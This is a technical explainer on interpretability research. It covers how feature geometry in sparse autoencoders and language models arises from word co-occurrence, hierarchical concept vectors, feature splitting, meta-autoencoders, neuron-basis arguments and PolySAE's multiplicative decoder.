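In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when features are correlated as they are in real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and other very common words. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared, so each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that ignores word order. They had 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation.

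They then trained a small network to compress each list into m numbers, such as 200 or 1,000, and rebuild the list from them. Like the tool that researchers apply to language models, this network is an autoencoder, but here it stands in for the language model itself. Since the features are known words, researchers can check directly which features are present and count how often they occur together.

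Let fᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be the word's direction. The network rebuilds the word as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ )

The term ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ is the signal from the word itself. The sum is the interference from all the other words, and bᵢ is the offset.

### When interference helps

Suppose two words always appear together and the network has only one dimension. It can give both words the direction 1/√2. When the words are present, each gets 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from interference by the other, which add up to the correct value of 1.

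The same can happen with many words if their covariance matrix, which records how each pair varies together, has rank at most m. A network without a ReLU can then store the patterns that account for all the variation, of which there are at most m, and rebuild every list perfectly. If each word is measured relative to its average, the interference on word i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is the part of fᵢ that the signal leaves out. Real text meets this condition only approximately, so the patterns that don't fit into m dimensions leave errors. A ReLU with a negative offset can still remove some of these errors.

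The low-rank solution also uses smaller weights. To rebuild each word from its own signal, ‖wᵢ‖² has to be about 1, so the squared weights for d words add up to about d. In the low-rank solution they add up to only m, because the matrix of all products wᵢ·wⱼ is a projection onto m dimensions, whose diagonal entries sum to m. The total drops from 2 to 1 in the two-word example, and from about 10,000 to 1,000 with 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours the low-rank solution.

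The argument compares two ideal cases. On real text, the low-rank solution also loses some information, and training balances that loss against the benefit of smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when training produces each solution.

### Circles and clusters

They first tried a simple case with 12 artificial features, one for each month. For each sample, they picked a point on a circle, made features near that point more likely to be on, and then switched each feature on or off independently. All the dependence between the features therefore came from a shared cause, the chosen point, as in the earlier example of legal text.

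The network's directions followed the circular pattern without a ReLU, but with one they did so only when the network had fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, the network stored the features as opposite pairs. Twelve features make six pairs, and each pair needs one dimension, so the pairs need at least six dimensions to fit. With 12 dimensions, every feature could have its own and the circle disappeared, so the circle reflected a shortage of dimensions as well as the correlations.

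In real text, January appears with February and December more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the word lists alone puts the months on a circle. In a network with 1,000 dimensions and a ReLU, the directions for the months formed the same circle. A decoder without a ReLU could rebuild the months from the stored numbers with an R² of 0.98. The weekday circle in language models could have a similar origin, and a version of the experiment on web text produced a circle of weekdays.

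Related words, such as sports or proper names, also formed clusters. The clusters were distinct in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but weight decay made them distinct again. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, were in sensible clusters. A feature's position relative to its neighbours can therefore be meaningful even when the network represents the feature inaccurately.

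Interference helps some words more than others. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could rebuild the 522 most frequent words to the required standard, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. Some of the 522 may pass this test without help from other words, because a very frequent word could have a dimension almost to itself.

### How "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas"

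When "Christmas" is the only word in the list, the network reconstructs it with a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise this value. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas", interference from the other words brings the value closer to 1. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel because the network represents the months as points around a circle. If related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU prevent most false positives.

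"Beatles" depends on context even more. The network barely reconstructs it when it appears alone, but its R² over the validation samples is above 0.5. The band members' surnames follow the same pattern.

This mechanism can create an interaction as defined earlier. Suppose the signal for "Christmas" is 0.7, "December" adds 0.3 and the offset is −0.5. "Christmas" alone gives 0.2, "December" alone gives 0 after the ReLU, and both together give 0.5. With neither word, the output is 0, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0 + 0 = 0.3. The network only adds the two words' directions, and the interaction comes entirely from the threshold. An interaction measured in a language model could have an equally simple cause.

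### Presence and value

Circles can also appear when features are uncorrelated. To explain this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish between features that code presence and features that code a value. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something, such as the word "cat", is there, and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle, that a linear formula can read from the vector. Value-coding features for latitude and longitude will arrange cities as on a map even if no two cities appear together more often than chance predicts.

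The researchers trained one network to predict which of eight directions one US city lies in from another, and a second to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. In the data, no city or number appeared more often with one partner than with another. For the first network, a linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an average R² of 0.98. In the second network, the relevant values were sines and cosines, which put the numbers on circles.

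They then removed different parts of the vectors. The table gives the accuracy of each network.

| What remained | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding features | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding features | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks worked almost as well without the dimensions outside the value-coding part, which made up over 90% of the total. The shape here reflects numbers that the network computes with, whereas the circle of months in the word lists reflects which words appear together.

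Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing value coding from the effects of co-occurrence by checking whether the shape matches the co-occurrences. A mismatch is good evidence for value coding, but a match doesn't rule it out. For example, neighbouring months appear together in text, but a model that calculates dates can also use their order. Both explanations may apply in language models, where Engels and colleagues found that changing the position on the weekday circle changes the answer to calendar questions.

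### General and specific concepts

Implication between features may have a characteristic geometry too. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived one for the last step of a language model in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. At this step, the model takes the dot product of its final activation vector with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more likely the token is to come next.

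Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by its effect on the model's output. Adding the "animal" vector to the activation vector should make animal words more likely without changing how likely "dog" is compared with "eagle". This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. Subtracting the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector gives a difference that shifts probability from other animals to mammals, which adding the "animal" vector must not do. Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this difference is therefore at right angles to the "animal" vector. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0), "mammal" could be (1, 1), with a difference of (0, 1).

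In the earlier absorption example, the merged latent's direction was p + c, the sum of the parent and child directions. The vector for a specific concept has the same form here, so the merged latent's direction may describe the specific concept reasonably well, even though the general latent wrongly fails to fire. Park and colleagues suggest that the concepts would be easier to separate if the two parts were "animal" and the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

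The researchers tested the prediction with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated a vector for each of the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, another small Google model. The cosine similarity between a parent category's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero, meaning the two were nearly perpendicular. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. However, the prediction held only after whitening, a transformation that makes the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions.

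The researchers also calculated the effect of moving the model's activation vector from "plant" towards "animal". The scores of animal words rose by 5.1 on average relative to plant words, while the scores of reptile words barely changed relative to mammal words (−0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the change follows directly from dot products with the unembedding vectors, and the researchers had used the same words to estimate the concept vectors.

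### Right angles for invented categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether the right angles reflect meaning. It found similar plots for emotions, nonsense categories and even random, untrained unembedding vectors. It argues that whitening pushes the vectors of different tokens towards right angles, so almost any invented hierarchy passes the test.

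A small example makes this clear. Suppose three tokens have perpendicular vectors a, b and c, each of length 1. We call all three "bleggs" and the first one a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members, "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with "lant" is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. The difference between "lant" and "blegg" is therefore exactly perpendicular to "blegg", although the categories mean nothing. (Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular.)

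In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described several that the researchers had since added. In one, they replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from zero. This is a weak test, because if two unrelated vectors have equal length and are at right angles, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is −0.71.

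A more informative baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys the meaning of each category but keeps the child's words a subset of the parent's. The right angles remained, as expected from the "blegg" example. The researchers then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The shuffled vectors now gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real vectors still gave cosines near zero. Real categories therefore have a common structure that holds across different samples of words, which the nested word lists alone don't explain.

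### A hierarchy from word counts

That common structure could still come from simple statistics of the text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words appear near each other more often the closer they are in WordNet. For their example of plants and animals, the fitted curve implies that a word and its direct parent occur together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, and two children of the same parent about 1.2 times as often.

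Nava and Wyart assumed that how often two words co-occur depends only on their distance in a regular tree and falls as that distance grows. They proved that the main directions of variation in word vectors built from these co-occurrences separate large branches first and smaller ones later. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors from text, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. In both cases, the match was clearly better than with shuffled labels.

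They also applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly at right angles to the parent vectors. This pattern can therefore appear without any part of a language model handling hierarchy in a special way.

The result shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but it doesn't show that Gemma acquired it this way. Nava and Wyart's theory covers word2vec-style vectors, not the training of a language model, and their tests exclude ambiguous words. They also accept that the arrangement may be useful to a model, whatever its origin.

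Both studies of Gemma concern vectors for single tokens at the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player. The paper instead looks for a linear map from the specific concept in an earlier layer to the general one in a later layer.

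### From word lists to a single token

The network trained on word lists can't represent who did what to whom, because the lists ignore word order. It still develops circles, clusters and directions that support one another. Related directions in a language model are therefore not evidence of composition on their own.

The comparison with language models is limited because the word lists capture correlations across 20 lines of text rather than on a single token. January and February often occur in the same 20 lines, but no token can be both words. The correlations in the word lists are thus closer to those in Li and colleagues' blocks of 256 tokens. A language model's vector for a token may also contain information about earlier words, which could introduce some of these wider correlations, but it is unclear how much.

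Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, to list at each position all the words that had appeared so far. It too developed clusters and a circle of months. But that task directly rewards storing earlier words, whereas a language model has to predict the next token and keeps only what helps with that.

Features whose directions overlap may occur together often or rarely. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that features share dimensions. Some share them because they rarely appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which saves space. Others share them because they are related, such as the days of the week, and their arrangement carries information.

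## Attempts to split latents into smaller parts

Counting how often two latents fire together treats each latent as a single unit, but a latent may be a bundle of several features. Suppose one latent stands for "red circle" and another for "red square". Their decoder directions overlap because both contain the direction for "red". If each token describes only one shape, the two latents also never fire together. The overlap shows only that the latents share a part, and they exclude each other because their shapes differ. To interpret such links, researchers need to know whether latents are bundles like these or atoms, which have no smaller parts.

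### Feature splitting

When Bricken and colleagues made their autoencoders wider, they often found that several specific latents replaced one general latent. They called this feature splitting. For example, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. In a wider autoencoder, three latents fired on base64, one on its letters, one on its digits and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The obvious interpretation is that a wider autoencoder picks up finer detail.

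Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They added latents one at a time from a wider autoencoder to a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some latents lowered the error because they supplied information that the narrower autoencoder lacked, while others raised it because they mostly repeated information it already had. Latents usually lowered the error if their decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower autoencoder.

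Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the narrowest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, error was 0.59 higher than on other text for the narrowest autoencoder and 0.29 higher for the wider one. Splitting can't account for a latent like this, because the narrowest autoencoder has no general latent that could have split into it.

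Many of the remaining latents were more specific versions of a single latent in the narrower autoencoder, as splitting predicts, but some resembled several of its latents. Leask and colleagues suggest that these are combinations of the latents they resemble, as "red circle" was in the toy experiments with two colours and two shapes. If so, widening an autoencoder would produce combinations of latents instead of indivisible units.

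*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes artificial data on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower loss than the best pair of latents. This is probably because, with so many directions, one lies close to almost any vector, so a single latent can nearly reconstruct it. An autoencoder can therefore split features even if the data contain no finer structure. The survey found no study showing that the latents in the split it discusses have distinct causal roles.

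### An autoencoder for decoder directions

Leask and colleagues looked for parts inside latents by training a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-autoencoder, on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilds each direction from a few units called meta-latents, just as an ordinary autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from a few latents. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 autoencoders. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction, so each meta-latent contributed to about 85 latents on average. With far too few meta-latents to give each latent its own, the meta-autoencoder must use directions that many latents share.

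The latent for Albert Einstein used six meta-latents. Five concern meaning (science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, and electricity) and one concerns spelling (words starting with a capital E). These labels are the researchers' summaries of descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could use the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick out that latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random latents and a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. Each meta-latent's description also drew on texts that activate the latents it contributes to, including the one being tested.

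Leask and colleagues also found that many meta-latents closely matched the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with a width of 3,072. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary autoencoder of about the same width and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in wide autoencoders are combinations of latents from narrow ones.

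This match is weaker evidence for composition than it seems. Activation vectors are approximately sums of the wide autoencoder's decoder directions, so the narrow autoencoder and the meta-autoencoder summarise much the same set of directions. If "apple", "pear" and "plum" have similar directions, both autoencoders are likely to learn a direction close to their average, whether or not the network uses "fruit" as a part.

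### The unexplained variance

The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. For directions of length 1, the unexplained remainder has a typical length of up to 0.67. The explained share is still far more than we would expect if the directions shared nothing, since by a rough calculation, the four best of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random vector with 768 entries.

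The remaining 45% may consist of more shared parts, which a larger meta-autoencoder or one with more active meta-latents would find. Some of it may be noise from training the first autoencoder. It may also contain information specific to each latent. None of the six parts of the Einstein latent distinguishes him from every other famous German scientist, and a meta-autoencoder has too few units to use one for a part found in only one latent. If the remainder contains this specific information, a latent's shared parts don't fully determine its meaning.

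Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the network uses these parts. If three latents have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another, a meta-latent along their average would explain two-thirds of the squared length of each. That similarity could come from co-occurrence in text alone, as it did for related words in Prieto and colleagues' network. The method also considers only decoder directions, not the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. Finding "Germany" in the Einstein latent therefore doesn't show that a separate latent for Germany fires on the same tokens.

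A direct test would be to remove the "Germany" part from the Einstein latent's direction and check whether the model gets worse at naming his country of birth but still links him to physics. Chanin and colleagues ran a similar test on the latent for "short" in their study of absorption. Leask and colleagues tested only whether people and models can interpret the parts.

### Penalising latents that others can rebuild

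In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson trained the two autoencoders together to discourage bundles from forming. The main autoencoder pays a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-autoencoder can rebuild easily:

loss = (usual loss) + λ₂ · (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here n is the number of latents, d̂ᵢ is the meta-autoencoder's reconstruction of direction dᵢ, λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty, and σ² determines how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. With σ² = 1, a perfectly reconstructed direction adds 1 to the sum, and one with a squared error of 0.45 adds 0.64. Training alternates between ten steps that update the main autoencoder, with the meta-autoencoder fixed, and five steps that update the meta-autoencoder to fit the new directions.

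For layer 20 of GPT-2 large, Levinson used 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents and compared nine settings of the penalty. The best setting reduced the mean absolute value of phi by 7.5% compared with a baseline autoencoder trained without the penalty. He chose that setting mainly because it had the lowest phi, so the figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The baseline had a mean of 0.00227, but four other autoencoders that he trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, and the reduction compared with those four is only about 2%.

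Levinson measured interpretability by having a language model write a description of each latent. A judge then used the description to distinguish a real example of the latent's activity from one in which the most active tokens had been replaced with random ones. The average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, so the judge was right about 62.4% of the time instead of 61.5%. When Levinson paired the latents of the two autoencoders by similarity, the latent from the penalised autoencoder had the higher score in 51.6% of pairs.

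Replacing the real activation vectors with the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 2.5%. With the penalty, the increase was 3.1%, and the reconstruction error was 9.3% higher than without it.

Levinson also tried the method on Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with 65,536 latents, but these had not finished training and he describes the results as only directional. The changes in phi were small and inconsistent. The interpretability score clearly improved at only one setting, the one that had worked best on GPT-2 large, where it rose by 8.6%.

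In his examples, latents for different senses of a word separate. On GPT-2 large, the ordinary autoencoder had one latent for "too", while the penalised one had a latent for excess ("too hot") and another for addition ("me too"). On Gemma, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers. The examples show that the method can separate alternatives, such as cookies as food and cookies as browser files, but they give little evidence about whether it can separate properties that apply together, such as Einstein being both German and a scientist. The new latents were not always easier to describe. The original latent for "too" scored 0.727, and its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

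A lower phi doesn't necessarily mean the latents are closer to the network's features. If Python implies computer code, accurate latents for the two should remain correlated. At the strongest penalty, mean absolute phi rose by 2.6% to 3.8% and reconstruction became much worse. Levinson suggests that a penalty this strong pushes directions apart even where they share real structure.

### A theory in which splitting ends

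Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting can be a temporary stage as autoencoders get wider. If wider autoencoders only ever produced finer splits or new bundles, no width would give a natural set of latents. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of atomic features with fixed directions, that at most K features are active at once, and that the directions are distinct enough to identify the active features. If features occur in all combinations and at varying strengths, no other set of units that describes every vector exactly can use fewer than K units per vector. A set with fewer units than there are atomic features must sometimes use at least 2K for a single vector. A latent for "blue square" can't replace "blue" and "square" in such a description, because it would be exact only if the strengths of the two features always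 had the same ratio.

Real autoencoders are usually too narrow to include every feature and can only approximate the vectors. Peng and colleagues prove that such an autoencoder still learns the most common features, and that a wider one adds rarer features while keeping the common ones. They call this the recovery principle. For width m, the guarantee covers each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m most common. It holds only if the number of active latents is suitable and each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, quadrupling the width only about doubles the number of features guaranteed to be recovered. In simulations, the autoencoders recovered far more features than guaranteed.

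Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them using autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many latents persist as width grows | Latents at width 4,096 that have a match at every greater width | 72.6% for one model, 69.4% for the other |
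| Autoencoders trained on different text share latents | Five sets of training text, width 16,384 | 26% to 59% shared, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Wide autoencoders recover both general and specific features | Word prefixes, cities and species | Best average recovery at every level at width 65,536 or 131,072 |

The third prediction is the most surprising, because splitting seems to remove general latents. Peng and colleagues explain it using an example with three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". With one latent, the autoencoder learns mostly "pet" with a little of the other two. With two latents, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so neither latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three features. They compare the combined latents to molecules made of atoms.

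Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are features with equal strength and perpendicular directions. A latent for "pet + cat" and a latent for "pet + dog" then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. They fire on different animals, so counting how often they fire together would show that they exclude each other. A meta-autoencoder would probably find "pet" as a shared part. If a third latent represents "pet" separately, the other two represent only "cat" and "dog". These two still exclude each other, but their directions are no longer similar, and whenever either fires, the "pet" latent fires too.

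Something similar happened with words that start with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on words that start with each of three longer prefixes.

| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, the missing words activated latents for the longer prefixes, and the directions of those latents also contained part of the direction for "a", much as in absorption. At the largest width, the autoencoder had a latent for "a" and one for each longer prefix. The median cosine similarity between latents for different prefixes fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. The widest autoencoder for one model had 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents, some of which formed a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

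Width may not have been the main cause of the recovery, though. The narrowest autoencoders could use 32 latents per text and the widest 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. The same could apply to Leask and colleagues' autoencoders, in which L0 rose only from 35 to 44 as the width increased from 768 to 98,304. Repeating the meta-autoencoder experiment on a wide autoencoder with a much higher L0 would test this.

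Allowing too many active latents has its own risks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes small networks trained on three artificial tasks that require only a limited number of features. As the autoencoders became wider, the number of features they found levelled off when the sparsity penalty was adequate, but kept growing at every width tested when it was weak.

Even under the theory's assumptions, implication leaves part of the answer undetermined. If a child feature c with strength z_c appears only with its parent p, then for any λ of at least zero

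z_p·p + z_c·c = (z_p + λz_c)·p + z_c·(c − λp)

The right-hand side also uses two latents, which fire on exactly the same inputs as the original features, but the child's direction is different. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the latents for a parent and its children fire on the right inputs. In such a case, co-occurrence counts would be reliable even though the similarity of decoder directions would not.

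The tests used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. Two features of such a vector can come from different sentences, so they don't have to apply to the same token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activation vectors inside language models next. Their matches also show only that latents are reproducible, which could reflect stable patterns in text.

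### Neurons as the basic units

Other researchers argued in 2026 that a language model's own neurons are better units than the latents of a second network. Each layer contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that takes the token's activation vector as input. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the token's activation vector. The fixed vector has the same role as a latent's decoder direction, but it is part of the model itself. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) raised the same objection.

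Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata studied neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how much weak activity he includes and on what counts as one job.

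In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given written descriptions of the neurons could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing neurons' activity with predictions based on the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching them off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

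*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the activation vector. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. It also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that steering a model's behaviour with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

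If neurons are the basic units, a latent may be a summary of what several neurons add, and two latents may be linked because the same neuron contributes to both. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron could give the latents for these two subjects overlapping decoder directions, even though the subjects rarely appear together.

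Other latents may correspond to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many latents in transcoders, which are sparse, wider replacements for an MLP, are "neurons in disguise". The latents that change when researchers retrain with a different random seed mostly don't match neurons. A dependence between two latents that match neurons is therefore more likely to reappear in another training run, and researchers can test it by switching off those neurons. Learned latents still score higher than neurons on standard tests of interpretability.

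Measuring dependence between neurons directly would require a threshold for counting a neuron as active, because a neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero. It would also involve many more pairs, because many more neurons than latents are active at once. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 expert neurons per layer for each token, which makes about 51,000 pairs, while 64 active latents make about 2,000.

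The number of neurons a model needs also grows with its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. The group had not yet checked for this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

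Interpretable neurons would also not prove that latents are indivisible. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to store extra features along overlapping directions (superposition) in the activation vectors passed between layers, but not in the neurons. Leask et al. and Levinson trained their autoencoders on those activation vectors, where superposition could still make latents necessary.

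## Autoencoders that model combinations of features

A meta-autoencoder decomposes latents into parts, but it still represents each latent as a sum of those parts. Some researchers have instead added multiplication to the autoencoder, so that two latents together can contribute something that neither contributes alone.

### What a sum can't represent

Suppose an ordinary sparse autoencoder has one latent for "star" and one for "coffee". Whatever their strengths, the sum of their contributions lies in the plane that contains their two decoder directions. If the model represents the company Starbucks with a direction outside that plane, these two latents can't produce it. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that an ordinary autoencoder must either give Starbucks a separate latent, which hides any connection with "star" and "coffee", or use the two general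 latents, which can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to involve both stars and coffee.

An ordinary autoencoder can still reconstruct Starbucks well with a third latent that its encoder activates only when both properties are present. The dispute is therefore about which description better matches what the network does.

### Adding products to the decoder

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and changes the decoder to

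x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z is the list of latent strengths and Az is the ordinary weighted sum of decoder directions. The list z ⊗ z contains the product of every pair of strengths, and B holds a direction for each pair. Γ does the same for triples. Training also sets the numbers λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the decoder is an ordinary one.

Suppose the direction for "star" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "coffee" is (0, 1, 0), and the direction for the pair is (0, 0, 1).

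| Star | Coffee | Sum only | Sum plus product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 4) |

The product gives the reconstruction a third dimension, which could stand for the brand. The earlier formula gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the third entry. Doubling both strengths doubles the first two entries and quadruples the third.

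Koromilas and colleagues cite Smolensky's tensor products as a model for this, but the products in their own model do not represent roles. Because z₁z₂ equals z₂z₁, the term for "duck" and "capybara" is the same whichever animal is on top.

### Sharing directions between pairs

With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs. For GPT-2 Small, a separate direction for each would take about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE avoids this by giving each latent i a short list of numbers uᵢ, which has 64 entries for GPT-2 Small. For each position r in the list, the decoder adds up zᵢuᵢᵣ over all latents, squares the total, and multiplies a learned direction cᵣ by the result. Squaring the total produces the products. With two latents and one position, it gives

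(z₁u₁ + z₂u₂)² = z₁²u₁² + 2z₁z₂u₁u₂ + z₂²u₂²

Koromilas and colleagues define the interaction strength of latents i and j as the length of the direction that belongs to their product:

Bᵢⱼ = λ₂ ‖Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ‖

Triples work the same way, with cubes instead of squares. The linear part of the decoder uses a longer version of the same lists, with 768 entries per latent. On GPT-2 Small, the whole change adds 688,130 parameters to about 25.2 million, an increase of about 2.7%.

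Using fewer numbers restricts what the decoder can represent. About a million numbers in the lists determine the interactions of all 134 million pairs, so adjusting them to improve one pair's interaction also alters many others.

The expansion above also contains z₁² and z₂², which aren't interactions. Suppose "star" and "coffee" both have u = 1 and the shared direction is (0, 0, ½). Each latent alone, at strength 1, then adds 0.5 to the third entry, and the two together add 2. The linear part can cancel the 0.5 by giving each latent a coefficient of −0.5 there, which restores the values 0, 0 and 1 from the table. But "star" alone at strength 2 now gives ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, the value for Starbucks. In general, unless the directions cᵣ are linearly dependent, every latent that interacts with another also has its own squared term. The product terms may therefore partly capture how a single latent's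 effect changes with its strength.

### Probing and reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and ordinary autoencoders on four models, with three ways of enforcing sparsity. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active. For each label in six text classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or the profession in a biography, they trained a classifier on the strength of the single latent that best separated the classes. The table shows how many points (out of 100) PolySAE added to the average F1 score.

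| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.8 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 5.8 | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it shrinks from the smallest model to the largest. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on some tasks fell. For example, with BatchTopK, the score for Amazon review sentiment fell from 71.1 to 56.4.

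These classifiers take only the strengths of the latents as input, not the product terms, so the gains show that the encoder learned more useful latents. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the product terms absorb variation that depends on context, which leaves each latent with a cleaner meaning. Consistent with this, giving the classifier five latents instead of one improved its performance less with PolySAE than with the ordinary autoencoder in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

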